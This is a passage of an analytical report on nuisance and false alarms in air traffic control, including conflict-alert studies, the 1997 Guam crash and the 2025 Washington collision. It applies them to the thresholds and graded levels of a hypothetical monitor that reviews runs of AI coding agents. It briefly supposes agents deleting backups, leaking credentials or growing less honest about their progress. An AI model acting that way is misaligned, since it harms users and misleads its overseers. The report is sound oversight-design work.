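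A snooze for an AI monitor would need different conditions. Suppose a reviewer dismisses an alert about an agent deleting files from a folder the user wanted to empty. The deletion does not become more dangerous because it takes ten minutes, so a timer would mostly bring back nuisance alerts. Bringing the alert back would make more sense if the agent began deleting files outside that folder or tried to delete the backups.

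**Cutting nuisance alerts should come before making alerts louder.** The study also recommends clearer text, better-placed speakers and tested volume settings, but it puts reducing nuisance alerts first. Controllers had already complained that some alerts were too loud. In the 1990s, accident investigators found that somebody at an FAA facility had muffled the altitude warning's speaker with paper and masking tape, and a louder speaker would only have given that person more reason to cover it.

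The case for cutting nuisance alerts first also counts against an NTSB suggestion to keep the alarm sounding until the controller clicks on the aircraft. A click would show that somebody had noticed the alert. But if 81% of conflict alerts are unnecessary, about four clicks in five would be extra work with no benefit, and controllers might start clicking without looking. The researchers' other main proposal, an alert with three levels of urgency, would make nuisance alerts less disruptive but not less frequent.

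### Whether nuisance alerts cause missed warnings

The case for cutting nuisance alerts first depends on the claim that they make people respond badly to real dangers. The 2007 study did not test this claim. It measured how common nuisance alerts were, and the researchers acknowledged that their data did not show how those alerts affected controllers' performance. None of the 1,573 conflict alerts and 480 altitude warnings ended in an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller letting aircraft come closer to each other or to an obstacle than the rules allow, so the researchers had no failures to explain.

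For that step they relied on research from other fields. One study found that anesthetists responded to only 3.4% of operating room alarms. The staff may have stopped paying attention, or they may have correctly ignored alarms that did not matter. The researchers also cited laboratory work suggesting that people do better with no alert than with one that is right less than 70% of the time.

The absence of operational errors also does not show that nuisance alerts are harmless, because the sample was too small to rule out harm. If one conflict alert in 525 ended in an error, a random sample of 1,573 alerts would still contain no errors about 5% of the time, even though the 36,705 alerts in the original records would have included about 70 errors. Accidents like those in the NTSB's letter are much rarer still.

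Treating every unanswered alert as unnecessary is also a problem because, as Allendoerfer and colleagues note, one possible reason for not responding is that the controller didn't see or hear the alert. If a desensitized controller overlooked a real conflict and the aircraft happened to stay far enough apart, the study would count the alert as a nuisance. The method could therefore count the harm it was meant to investigate as evidence that the alert was useless. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to know what the controller noticed, which Allendoerfer and colleagues suggest studying by interviewing controllers promptly or tracking their eyes in simulations.

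Unnecessary alerts may also differ in how much they damage trust. An alert about two aircraft that were never going to meet gives the controller a reason to doubt the software, whereas an alert about a conflict the controller has just dealt with is annoying but confirms that the software can recognize a conflict. Counting both kinds together gives a reasonable measure of wasted interruptions, but a poorer measure of how often the software gives false alarms. Wickens and colleagues later used similar field data to look directly for a "cry wolf" effect.

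#### Conflict alerts in West Africa

*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, Cranfield University, 2024) reports a much more extreme case. Three experienced controllers reviewed all 315 conflict alerts recorded in one area of West African airspace over 11 months and judged 313 (99.4%) to be false. The paper gives the percentage as 99.9% in one place and 99.99% in others.

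Most of the false alerts occurred because the system combined position reports from radar with reports that the aircraft broadcast, and sometimes failed to recognize that both described the same aircraft. In 229 cases it displayed one aircraft as two and warned that they were about to collide. Another 29 alerts involved only duplicate positions, with no real aircraft in conflict. The other 55 false alerts involved two aircraft that were safely apart. The researchers attribute these mainly to controllers who closed an aircraft's flight record shortly before it left their airspace, probably to reduce the number of flights they had to manage.

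This case best illustrates what the view recommends. Fixing the duplicate positions would remove 258 alerts and leave 57, two of them true, raising precision from 0.6% to 3.5%. Persuading controllers to keep flight records open could remove most of the rest. Neither change requires a higher threshold, so neither should make the system miss more real conflicts.

The evidence of harm is weaker. Diack and colleagues surveyed 26 controllers. Of these, 73% said the false alerts increased their workload, and 38% said these alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic. Seven (27%) said they switched the alerts off because there were so many. The other 19 said they still examined each alert before acknowledging it. If that is accurate, most of these controllers kept checking alerts that were false more than 99% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people stop caring once most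 alarms are false. But people may describe what they are supposed to do instead of what they do, and the survey included no check on this.

They may have kept looking partly because there were so few alerts. The whole area had fewer than one a day, compared with 7,393 in a week, or about 44 an hour, at the Southern California facility in the FAA's records. A person can investigate one false alert a day without much effort. Reviewers' response may therefore depend on how many useless alerts they receive as well as on what share are useless, though the two places differ in too many other ways to prove it.

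No incidents followed any of the 315 alerts. The study had only two true alerts, too few to show whether controllers would respond reliably to a real one. Controllers also had other accurate tools that warned of possible conflicts earlier, so they did not depend on the conflict alert for safety.

#### The Washington collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. A conflict alert had sounded in the control tower about 20 seconds earlier. In a presentation to the NTSB, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Wilson (2026) reports that conflict alerts were common at that tower and calls desensitization "a concern".

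The controller's actions do not closely match the cry-wolf effect. According to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), he asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight less than two seconds after the alert became audible. Three seconds later he told them to pass behind it, but a transmission from the helicopter blocked part of the instruction. The crew said they could see the aircraft, and he let them continue. FAA rules called for a safety alert telling the pilots where the other aircraft was and how to avoid it, but he did not give one to either crew.

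The controller therefore responded quickly but did too little. He also remembered noticing the conflict while scanning the traffic, so it is unclear whether the alert prompted him. Homendy instead attributes the weak response to overload. The controller was handling 12 aircraft and doing two controllers' jobs, and there had been 29 radio transmissions in the previous two minutes. Asking a short question took less thought than working out a full safety alert. He also expected the helicopter crew to keep clear because they had already said they would.

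The supervisor's behavior fits desensitization better, since he did not remember the alert sounding. But he had been working for more than four hours, and the NTSB attributed his reduced alertness to that and to complacency. With fewer nuisance alerts, he might have noticed this one, but the controller would still have had as many aircraft to handle and no more time to choose an instruction. In its 2026 recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA for more noticeable and meaningful conflict alerts, based on the severity of the conflict.

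## The view that false alerts are tolerable and misses cost more

The opposing view is that designers should set the alert threshold low and let operators sort through the extra alerts, because a false alert takes up a few seconds or minutes of somebody's attention, whereas a miss can kill people. Most designers already do this. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls it the "fail-safe approach" and attributes the many false alarms in almost all safety-related work to it. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* likewise reports that alarms across industries produce too many false positives because designers want to avoid misses.

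The approach works only if operators keep responding to true alerts despite the false ones. The best field evidence that they do comes from US air traffic controllers.

### Conflict alerts at five en route centers

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for the cry-wolf effect in radar tracks and alert records for 495 conflict alerts at five en route centers. They expected to find it because others had partly blamed it for some aircraft collisions and health care research had linked false alarms to poor responses.

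They used the tracks to judge whether each alert was true and whether the aircraft then lost separation. They counted a change in an aircraft's path as a response and measured how long after the alert it came.

Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centers. If false alerts lead controllers to ignore the system, controllers at centers with a higher share of false alerts should have missed more true alerts or responded later. The researchers found no sign of either, and losses of separation were not more common at those centers.

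Centers with more false alerts had more unanswered alerts, but this would happen even if controllers judged every alert correctly. If they acted on all the true alerts and none of the false ones, they would leave 28% of alerts unanswered at the first center and 58% at the second. The cry-wolf effect would mean that controllers left true alerts unanswered, and the researchers found no evidence that the extra nonresponses were to true alerts.

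The result is more surprising because laboratory work cited by Allendoerfer and colleagues, which Wickens also co-wrote, suggested that people do better with no alert than with one that is right less than 70% of the time. At the five centers, only 55% of alerts were true on average, yet the expected harm did not appear.

Wickens and colleagues attribute this to controllers watching the traffic themselves. Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the software raised the alarm. When an alert sounds, they can compare it with what they already know about the two aircraft. They can easily dismiss a false alert about a pair they have just checked, and doing so need not make them doubt the next alert, because they will check that one against the traffic too.

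The exception to this explanation is conflicts that are harder to picture from a radar display. For these, the researchers found that controllers relied on the alert system more but complied with its alerts less. They concluded that the FAA does not need to change the alert software substantially, though it might improve how the system handles these conflicts.

Two years earlier, Allendoerfer and colleagues had told the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts "a top priority". Wickens had commented on their data analysis, so the two groups knew each other's work, but they gave the agency nearly opposite advice.

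### Why 45% and 87% can both be right

The 2007 study estimated that 87% of en route conflict alerts were unnecessary. This is consistent with the 45% figure because the 87% covers every alert that controllers apparently had no use for, including many about real conflicts. If the two samples were similar and every false alert was also unnecessary, 100 en route alerts would divide as follows.

| Kind of alert | Number |
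|---|---|
| False | 45 |
| True but unnecessary | 42 |
| Necessary | 13 |

The 42 true but unnecessary alerts may have helped to keep up controllers' trust in the software.

The two studies are not fully consistent. In the 2007 study, controllers left 62 of every 100 en route alerts unanswered. Even if those included all 45 false alerts, the other 17 would be true alerts. Yet none of the alerts in that study ended in an operational error, which is odd because an alert is true only if the aircraft would have lost separation without any action. Some of the 17 may have involved military flights that were close together by prior arrangement. The two groups may also have classified alerts as true or false differently.

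That line is hard to draw even within one research group. A conference version of the study, also from 2009, reports 497 alerts, 47% of them false, while the journal article reports 495, 45% of them false. That is about 234 false alerts in the conference version and 223 in the journal article. Dropping two alerts cannot explain a difference of about 11, so the researchers probably reclassified several. The change is too small to affect the conclusion.

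### What the comparison between centers can establish

The study compared centers that differ in many ways besides their false alerts. A center with complicated traffic may get more false alerts and also have controllers who watch more closely, which could hide a cry-wolf effect. There were also only five centers. If each counts as one data point, a correlation between false alerts and missed true alerts would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant.

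There were more individual alerts, but too few to reveal a rare failure. About 272 of the 495 were true, or 54 per center. Suppose controllers missed 2% of true alerts at a center with few false ones and 6% at a center with many. They would be making a dangerous error three times as often at the second center, but with 54 true alerts at each, the difference would be about one miss versus three, which could easily be chance.

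Most of the true alerts were also a poor test of the cry-wolf effect. A controller who has already turned an aircraft cannot respond late to the alert that follows. The effect would show up in alerts about conflicts the controller has not noticed, which are scarce. If the 13% from the 2007 study held here, controllers first responded after the alert in only about 64 cases, or 13 per center. Acting early is good for safety, but it makes a cry-wolf effect harder to detect in this study.

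Radar tracks also leave out much of what controllers do. In the 2007 study, which used voice recordings, 91% of the aircraft that received a response were given a traffic advisory or alert, and only about a third received an instruction to change course, height or speed. An advisory usually leaves no trace on radar, so a controller who promptly warned two pilots about each other would look the same in the tracks as one who ignored the alert. En route radar also updates an aircraft's position only every 12 seconds, so a cry-wolf effect that delayed controllers by three or four seconds would be hard to see.

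False alerts were also not rare at any center, with the lowest share at 28%. Controllers may lose some of their responsiveness at a share below that, in which case all five centers would look alike and the comparison would not show how much better controllers might respond if nearly every alert were true. The results also can't be extended to the West African airspace where Diack and colleagues found almost every alert to be false.

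Controllers are also unusual reviewers, because they are trained professionals whose job is to keep watching the traffic, and FAA orders require them to evaluate every conflict alert. The alerts were mostly routine, since a true alert predicts a loss of separation and most losses of separation are far from a collision. In three of the accidents in the NTSB's 2006 letter, no controller acted on a timely warning, but a sample of 495 alerts would be very unlikely to contain a similar case.

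The study is still good evidence against a strong version of the cry-wolf claim, that experienced controllers stop responding simply because about half their alerts are false. It is much weaker evidence for leaving the software alone, because it could not have detected a small or rare loss of response, which may be enough to cause an accident.

### The argument from cost

Suppose, however, that operators do respond equally well at any threshold. The best threshold is then the one with the lowest expected cost:

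expected cost = (number of misses × cost of a miss) + (number of false alerts × cost of a false alert)

The hypothetical AI monitor from the first section checks 100,000 runs a day, of which 10 are seriously bad. Suppose a reviewer takes ten minutes to dismiss a false alert, at a cost of $20, and each bad run that nobody stops does $100,000 of damage. The table compares the two thresholds from that section.

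| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs missed per day | 1 | 5 |
| False alerts per day | about 1,000 | about 100 |
| Cost of misses | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Cost of false alerts | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | $120,000 | $502,000 |

The low threshold costs less than a quarter as much as the high one, even though more than 99% of its alerts are false. This result doesn't depend much on the exact prices. Moving to the high threshold removes 900 false alerts but adds four misses, so the low threshold is cheaper whenever a miss costs more than 225 times as much as a false alert. In this example, that is $4,500, which is low for a deleted database or a leaked credential.

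The same reasoning gives a rule for a single run. Let q be the probability that the run is bad. Sending it to a reviewer is worthwhile if the expected damage exceeds the cost of the review:

q × $100,000 > $20, or q > 0.02%

A designer who follows this rule will send a reviewer any run with more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of being bad. A well-chosen threshold should then produce low precision, so complaints that most alerts are false do not show that the threshold is wrong.

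With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the rule also requires a run to be only twice as suspicious as the average one to qualify. If a miss cost $200,000 or more, even an average run would be worth reading, and the company would have little need for a monitor.

Reviewers' time is limited in practice. Reviewing the low threshold's 1,009 daily alerts would take 168 hours, enough work for 21 people on eight-hour shifts. By this calculation, the company should hire them. If it has only five reviewers, they can open 240 cases a day. If they took cases in random order, they would reach about two of the nine true ones. With the high threshold, they could read the whole queue and find all five true cases in it. Starting with the highest scores would avoid that loss, but reviewers would then seldom reach the extra cases that the low threshold was meant to catch.

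### The Guam crash of 1997

The NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) describes how the FAA disabled almost all of a minimum safe altitude warning in Guam two and a half years before a crash that the warning might have prevented.

The FAA had installed the system for Guam's approach controllers in 1990. It covered a circle with a radius of 55 nautical miles around the radar, and it raised many alerts that controllers considered false. As a temporary solution, the FAA introduced software in February 1995 that blocked every alert within 54 miles. The warning then worked only in an outer ring one mile wide, which was about 4% of the original area and not near the airport.

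The temporary solution stayed in place. FAA evaluators noticed it in July 1995 but listed it as an "informational" item, which required no action. New software in April 1996 kept the same block, and evaluators left it out of their next evaluation, in April 1997. After the accident, the agency could not tell investigators the specific reasons for the change.

On August 6, 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 approached Guam at night through rain showers. The glideslope, a radio signal that guides pilots down at the correct angle, was out of service for repairs. The captain descended too early, and the aircraft hit a hill about three miles from the airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the flight crew. It listed several contributing factors, including the captain's fatigue, the airline's poor training, the FAA's decision to block the warning, and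 the FAA's failure to manage the system properly.

FAA staff and investigators later ran the radar data through the system without the block. It would have flashed and sounded an alarm 64 seconds before the crash. The approach controller had already handed the aircraft to the airport tower by then, so he would have had to call the tower controller, who would have had to warn the crew. The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds was long enough. Its analysis of the flight data suggests that the aircraft would probably have cleared the hill if the crew had started climbing 12 seconds before impact, which leaves about 52 seconds for two controllers and the pilots to react.

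The warning might still have failed. The approach controller was on the telephone to another center when the alarm would have sounded, and he had stopped monitoring the flight. A separate altitude warning appeared on his other display six seconds before the crash and stayed there for at least 23 seconds afterward, but it made no sound and he did not act on it. The crew had not changed the descent in response to several automated altitude callouts. When a cockpit alert warned about their rate of descent, the first officer replied, "sink rate okay".

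Even so, blocking the warning had saved controllers very little time. The FAA restored the system 17 days after the crash, and controllers then had about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, the block had spared them about 16,000 alarms over roughly 900 days. If each alarm would have taken 20 seconds of a controller's attention, the block saved about 90 hours. If the warning had even a modest chance of preventing the crash, saving those hours was far from worth it.

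Looking only at Guam exaggerates the case somewhat, because warnings that the FAA silenced elsewhere may never have been needed. At Aspen, Colorado, for example, the FAA had taken the altitude warning out of service because mountains caused so many false alerts. But a similar failure had happened before Guam. In 1989, a USAir Boeing 737 descended too early near Kansas City and struck four cables. No alert sounded because the plane was inside an area where the FAA had blocked alerts to reduce false ones. The NTSB asked the FAA to keep such areas as small as possible. The NTSB closed that recommendation as satisfied in January 1994, the same month the FAA delivered the new software to Guam.

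Supporters of cutting nuisance alerts can fairly answer that they would not have blocked alerts in 96% of the area, as the FAA did. The FAA evidently had a less drastic remedy, because it adjusted the system's settings to reduce false alerts before restoring it. The crash is strong evidence against removing nuisance alerts without checking which true alerts would also be lost, and for giving any temporary block an expiry date.

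### Whether operators stay the same

When the Airbus A330 came in too low at the same airport in 2002, the altitude warning sounded in the control room, but it did not protect the flight because the controller called nobody. Nuisance alerts may have been only part of the reason the controller did not call.

The cost calculation leaves out this possibility. It counts a bad run as stopped once the monitor flags it, which assumes that reviewers respond to a true alert as reliably when they receive 1,009 alerts a day as when they receive 105. If they do not, the extra alerts, besides taking ten minutes each, make reviewers less likely to act on the clearest cases, including those that the high threshold would have caught.

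We can use the costs above to calculate how far the response rate can fall at the low threshold before that threshold becomes more expensive than the high one. Suppose reviewers act on all five true alerts at the high threshold, for a total cost of $502,000 a day. At the low threshold, they receive nine true alerts.

| True alerts acted on at the low threshold | Bad runs not stopped | Total daily cost |
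|---|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | 1 | $120,000 |
| 7 of 9 | 3 | $320,000 |
| 6 of 9 | 4 | $420,000 |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | $520,000 |
| 3 of 9 | 7 | $720,000 |

The low threshold is the better choice as long as reviewers act on at least six of the nine. That leaves considerable room for a cry-wolf effect. Giving misses more weight would not add much room, because the total damage would then depend almost entirely on which threshold stops more bad runs. Reviewers' response could conceivably fall far enough to reverse the result. The refusal rate among Anthropic's coding testers fell by about 70% over a session, and an equal fall from nine of nine would leave reviewers acting on only about three. Reviewers of flagged runs may stay more responsive than those testers, who saw every request.

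The best evidence that response stays steady comes from the five en route centers, where between 28% and 58% of alerts were false. The hypothetical monitor's share of false alerts is higher, at about 95% with the high threshold and about 99% with the low one.

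## The view that alerts should be graded

A graded alert has several levels, unlike the on-or-off alert assumed in the dispute over where to set the threshold. The software can flag a distant or doubtful hazard quietly and keep its loudest signal for the most serious cases. Supporters hope to keep a low threshold, which misses few hazards, while making many false alerts less disruptive.

Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended graded alerts to the FAA for this reason. They also expected controllers who rarely heard the loudest sound to be less inclined to turn it down.

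### Urgency, severity and likelihood

Designers can grade an alert by urgency (how soon the hazard will arrive), severity (how bad it will be) or likelihood (how probable it is). These measures can produce different grades. Suppose aircraft must stay three nautical miles apart, and a controller is watching three pairs.

| Pair | Time until the aircraft are too close | Closest projected distance | Chance that they get too close |
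|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 seconds | 2.8 miles | 80% |
| B | 75 seconds | 0.1 miles | 50% |
| C | 60 seconds | 2 miles | 98% |

Pair A ranks first by urgency, although its aircraft will barely break the rule. Pair B ranks first by severity because its aircraft may collide, and pair C ranks first by likelihood. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives the expected harm, which is a good basis for deciding whether a case deserves attention, but it doesn't account for time. Pair B has by far the largest expected harm, yet a controller who deals with pair A first may still have most of a minute left for pair B.

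Allendoerfer and colleagues would give the highest level to a severe problem that is about to happen and the lowest to a minor one that is far off. This leaves open how to rank a severe problem that is far off against a minor one that is about to happen. For air traffic control they favored urgency, because the alerts exist to prevent any loss of separation, however small. Urgency matters less to someone reading a finished run, and OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents grades by severity.

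Likelihood is the hardest of the three to calculate. In the researchers' example, the software projects a loss of separation in 75 seconds, but only 5% of similar situations on record ended in one. The software would alert only when the likelihood crossed a set level. But controllers intervened in some of those earlier situations. If they prevented most of the losses, the recorded rate will be misleadingly low, and the software will give a dangerous situation a low grade. An AI monitor that learns from past runs would have the same problem wherever a reviewer stopped the agent in time.

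Designers also mix the scales without meaning to. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin suggest four priorities for controllers' alerts. The top two depend on urgency. The first is for immediate danger, such as an occupied runway, and the second is for a risk that will soon need action, such as a predicted conflict. The third is for information that may require action, and the fourth is for diagnostic messages and equipment failures, such as a radar outage. A radar outage could affect every aircraft on the display, so ranking it last makes sense only if controllers will learn of it quickly another way.

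### Warning, caution and advisory in the cockpit

Pilots have worked with graded alerts for decades. The FAA's rule on flight crew alerting, 14 CFR 25.1322, sets three levels for transport-category airplanes, which include airliners.

| Level | What the condition requires of the crew | Color | Attention-getting cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediate awareness and immediate response | Red | Through at least two senses |
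| Caution | Immediate awareness and a later response | Amber or yellow | Through at least two senses |
| Advisory | Awareness, and possibly a later response | Any color except red or green | No two-sense requirement |

The senses can be sight, hearing or touch, so a red light with a bell would meet the requirement for a warning. The levels depend on how urgently the crew must notice and respond. A serious failure can therefore be a caution if the crew has time to work through a checklist.

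The rule also requires designers to minimize the effects of false and nuisance alerts, in particular by preventing inappropriate or unnecessary alerts. It sets no maximum rate of false alerts. If the alerting system fails and its noise interferes with flying, the crew must be able to silence it. The control must not be so easy to reach that pilots use it by accident or out of habit, and the cockpit must clearly show that the alert is off. Designers must also limit their use of red, amber and yellow for purposes other than alerting.

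The FAA's guidance on the rule, advisory circular 25.1322-1 (2010), defines a false alert as one caused by a failure of the alerting system or its sensors. An alert is a nuisance if the system is working as designed but the alert is inappropriate or unnecessary for the situation. By those definitions, most of the false conflict alerts that Wickens and colleagues counted would be nuisance alerts, because the radar and the software were working.

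An AI developer could copy this scheme's practice of defining each level by the response it requires, and could also restrict other uses of the warning colors so that they keep their meaning. Sorting events into levels is harder to copy. Engineers can decide in advance that an engine fire is a warning, but a conflict between aircraft grows gradually from harmless to deadly, so somebody has to choose where one level ends and the next begins. AI agents present both kinds of problem. A developer can decide in advance that any attempt to delete backups belongs at the top level, but there is no obvious point at which to raise the alert level for an agent that slowly becomes less honest about its progress.

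### A three-level conflict alert

Allendoerfer and colleagues sketched a conflict alert graded by the time left until the projected loss of separation. The alert would change the data block, the label beside each aircraft on the radar display.

| Level | Time left | What the controller should do | How the alert appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notification | Long | Monitor the pair. A traffic advisory to the pilots is recommended, but no immediate instruction is necessary. | The letters "CA" flash slowly in red above the call sign. No sound. |
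| 2. Alert | Short | Give monitoring high priority. A traffic advisory is required. A traffic alert and an immediate instruction are recommended. | The whole data block turns red and flashes slowly. A slow, low-pitched tone sounds. |
| 3. Alarm | Loss of separation is imminent | Give it the highest priority. A traffic alert and an immediate instruction are required, preferably in urgent wording. | The whole data block turns red and flashes fast. A fast, high-pitched tone sounds. |

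The levels suit controllers' existing preference for giving advisories rather than instructions. The researchers explain that an advisory takes little work, while after an instruction to turn, the controller must check the new path for conflicts and perhaps enter the change in the computer.

Grading would also make a long look-ahead time easier to tolerate. An early alert about two aircraft that are about to turn away from each other would be a few flashing letters, and many such alerts would clear silently. The alarm would sound immediately if two aircraft suddenly turned toward each other.

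All three levels use red, which the cockpit rule reserves for warnings. Air traffic displays already used yellow for other information, so the researchers advised against using it for alerts and accepted red or orange. If a system used both, red should mark the more urgent situation. Their example distinguishes the levels by the amount of red text, the rate of flashing and the sound, but these differences may be hard to notice in a bright, noisy tower. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin suggest giving each priority its own shape as well as its own color, because sunlight and viewing angle can alter colors on a screen.

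US air traffic controllers' conflict alert has only one form, but their separate tools together give them something close to graded alerts. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin describe an en route program that shows a steady visual marker up to 20 minutes before a possible conflict, long before the conflict alert. Near airports, controllers can silence a conflict alert, but the system stops suppressing it once the aircraft are closer than the minimum distance.

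### How a second level changes the queue

The developer of the hypothetical AI monitor from the earlier sections can grade alerts by likelihood, using both thresholds instead of choosing one. The low threshold produced about 1,009 alerts a day, nine of them true, and the high threshold produced about 105, five of them true. Runs above the high threshold go to an upper level, and runs between the two thresholds go to a lower one.

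| | Alerts per day | True alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper level | 105 | 5 | 4.8% |
| Lower level | 904 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Both | 1,009 | 9 | 0.9% |

An upper-level alert is about 11 times as likely to be true as a lower-level one. Suppose the company has five reviewers, who together can open 240 cases a day. If they read the whole upper level and 135 cases from the lower one, they would reach between five and six of the nine true alerts on an average day. If they instead took cases from the undivided queue in random order, they would reach about two.

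For a queue, however, sorting cases by score would work as well as assigning levels. Levels are more useful when an alert may interrupt someone, because a sorted order does not determine whether to page a person at night or leave a note for the morning.

### Experiments with likelihood alarms and spoken alerts

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested the idea in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*. The participants' main task was tracking, a standard laboratory test of continuous manual control. They also watched four numbers and judged whether they came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. A simulated monitor indicated how likely a signal was, using a color-coded display in one version and synthetic speech in another.

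The experimenters found that an automated monitor could improve performance on both tasks. The likelihood displays helped people divide their attention without necessarily adding to the demands on it, and people used the extra information in their decisions. Allendoerfer and colleagues, who cite the experiment in support of their proposal, report that the benefits were especially clear under high workload.

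Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared likelihood alarms with ordinary on/off alarms in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*. Their participants also did two tasks at once, and some could check an alarm against the underlying data. With likelihood alarms, people reported more trust in the system, complied with more alarms and did better on both tasks. People handled both kinds of alarm better when they could check the data, but checking hurt their performance on the other task only with on/off alarms.

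That last result is most relevant to people who review AI alerts, because they can usually open the record of a run but can't open every one. A likelihood level helps them choose which to open. But both experiments graded alarms by likelihood, so neither shows that grading by urgency or severity works. An experiment also needs enough true signals to measure how people respond, while reviewers may go days without one.

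*The Impact of Alerting Design on Air Traffic Controllers' Response to Conflict* (Kearney, Li and Lin, 2016) tested a different way of making alerts more informative. Controllers in Ireland and four other European countries used a system that gave the same four beeps for three hazards: a conflict between aircraft, an aircraft flying too low, and an aircraft about to enter restricted airspace. The researchers replaced the middle two beeps with a spoken word, "conflict", "altitude" or "airspace", without changing the alert's length. Seventy-seven qualified Irish controllers then heard either the original alert or the new one while looking at a radar picture with 18 aircraft, and marked the aircraft that had caused the alert.

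Controllers who heard the words responded significantly faster, especially to conflicts and airspace warnings. Experience did not significantly affect response times for those two. The participants were professionals using pictures from their own system, which makes this stronger evidence about controllers than a tracking task. But they knew a true alert was coming, and they only had to find the aircraft, not fix the problem. The words also named the type of hazard but not its severity. The experiment supports the more general idea that an alert should include information the operator would otherwise have to look for.

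### The Washington collision

The 2025 collision near Reagan Washington National Airport brought grading back to the FAA's attention. Three algorithms can set off the conflict alert there: one for aircraft converging on straight paths, one for conflicts involving maneuvers, and one for aircraft that are simply too close. According to the NTSB analysis that Homendy gave to Congress, the alert looks and sounds the same whichever algorithm activates, so the controller has to use other information to work out how serious the conflict is.

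Controllers at the airport told investigators that they often received alerts for aircraft on diverging paths, and that some alerts continued after they had dealt with the problem. In the 30 minutes before the collision, the alert was audible behind 18 of the controller's radio transmissions. The number of alerts may have been higher or lower, since one alert could last through several transmissions and others could start and stop between them. Because the alert was heard so often, its sound alone gave the controller very little information.

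The controller spoke within two seconds of the first alert audible on the recording, but the NTSB puts his response about six seconds after the alert activated. The alert therefore began about 26 seconds before the collision. He had been finishing an exchange with a medical helicopter some 16 miles away. Controllers and aircraft need at least 20 seconds to respond, so the six-second delay left almost no spare time. A distinct alarm for the most serious conflicts might have made him break off the exchange sooner.

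It might also have changed what the controller did. The NTSB concluded that a standard safety alert, which ends with the word "immediately", could have averted the collision if he had given one to either crew. The top level of the three-level proposal requires this kind of call, and a controller who had trained with it might have given one out of habit.

A quiet early level could have helped too. The controller told the helicopter crew about the jet roughly two minutes before the collision and meant to tell the jet's crew about the helicopter, but other tasks came first. A notification might have reminded him if it had come early enough. But the jet was circling to a different runway, so software that extended its path in a straight line might not have predicted the conflict much sooner.

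Grading may not have saved the flight, mainly because the controller seems to have recognized the danger anyway. He told investigators that after the alert activated he noticed the helicopter was "way closer" to the jet than it should have been. A louder alarm would have confirmed what he already knew, but it would not have reduced his workload or given him an instruction to read out.

Grading might also have worked badly at this airport. The two aircraft were 1.05 nautical miles apart about 19 seconds before the collision. At the same closing speed, they would have been about 1.4 miles apart when the conflict alert began, already inside the standard minimum of 1.5 miles. They would probably also have been less than 500 feet apart in height, the alternative minimum. An alert graded by the time left before a loss of standard separation would therefore have started at the top level. But the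 standard minimum did not apply when pilots kept apart by sight, as helicopter pilots there usually did. The Air Current reports that the helicopter's route left only 75 feet of vertical clearance from the jet's path. Many uneventful passes could therefore have set off the top level too.

Grading alerts by severity would have been better than grading them by urgency only if the software could tell a close pass from a collision, which is difficult when the two differ by less than a hundred feet. The FAA has since suspended visual separation between helicopters and airplanes in most controlled airspace, which should prevent many routine close passes and make the remaining alarms more meaningful.

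#### What the NTSB asked for and how the FAA answered

The NTSB concluded that clearer severity cues would reduce the mental work of handling alerts and would probably speed up responses to the most critical ones. On February 17, the NTSB (2026) asked the FAA for conflict alerts based on severity (Recommendation A-26-20) and for controller training on the improved system (A-26-21).

An FAA manager had testified that available software improvements could give each of the three algorithms its own color or sound. This would be useful, but it is not quite what the NTSB asked for. An alert from the algorithm that looks for aircraft already close together may well be more urgent than one based on a projection, but a projected head-on collision is more severe than two aircraft flying side by side slightly too close. If alerts were colored by algorithm, controllers would know why an alert went off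 but would still have to infer how bad the conflict was.

The FAA's replies became public on May 18. According to The Air Current, the agency considered seven of the 33 recommendations fully addressed and planned to fully address more than half by the end of 2027. It was only "reviewing" or "evaluating" many others, with an update on all of them due by May 31, 2027. The article does not include the FAA's answer on conflict alerts.

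In September, the NTSB classified 11 of the FAA's 33 replies as unacceptable. Airways Magazine's *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations* explains that this can mean the FAA disagreed, offered an inadequate alternative or failed to act within a reasonable time. The board publicly singled out a different recommendation, on cockpit traffic displays, so it is unclear whether it accepted the FAA's answer on conflict alerts.

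Congress might act separately. The ALERT Act, as published in April (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would set up a task force to identify improvements to the conflict alert. *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the NTSB was still urging lawmakers in late July to reconcile the House and Senate safety bills. The FAA's own researchers had already offered a draft answer to the task force's question in 2007.

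### Where one level should end and the next begin

Allendoerfer and colleagues say the main difficulty in grading alerts by urgency is choosing the breakpoints between levels. They would base the breakpoints on how long people need to act, but they had not yet calculated reaction times precise enough to use, and they asked the FAA for more research.

By their rough figures, controllers and pilots need at least 20 seconds to respond, and en route radar updates a position only every 12 seconds. The top level should therefore begin at least 32 seconds before the projected loss of separation, or the alarm could come too late for some pairs of aircraft. But each extra second of warning adds more top-level nuisance alerts for aircraft that were about to turn away anyway.

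A designer of an on/off alert has to solve the same problem with a single breakpoint, and a mistake matters more because a conflict wrongly placed below the breakpoint produces no alert. In a graded system, a conflict placed one level too low still produces a weaker alert, which can strengthen as the danger approaches. Grading adds one complication, because a case near a boundary could jump between levels every time the radar updates. The software can avoid this by raising the level at once and lowering it only after the situation has stayed better for a while.

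### When nobody reads the lowest level

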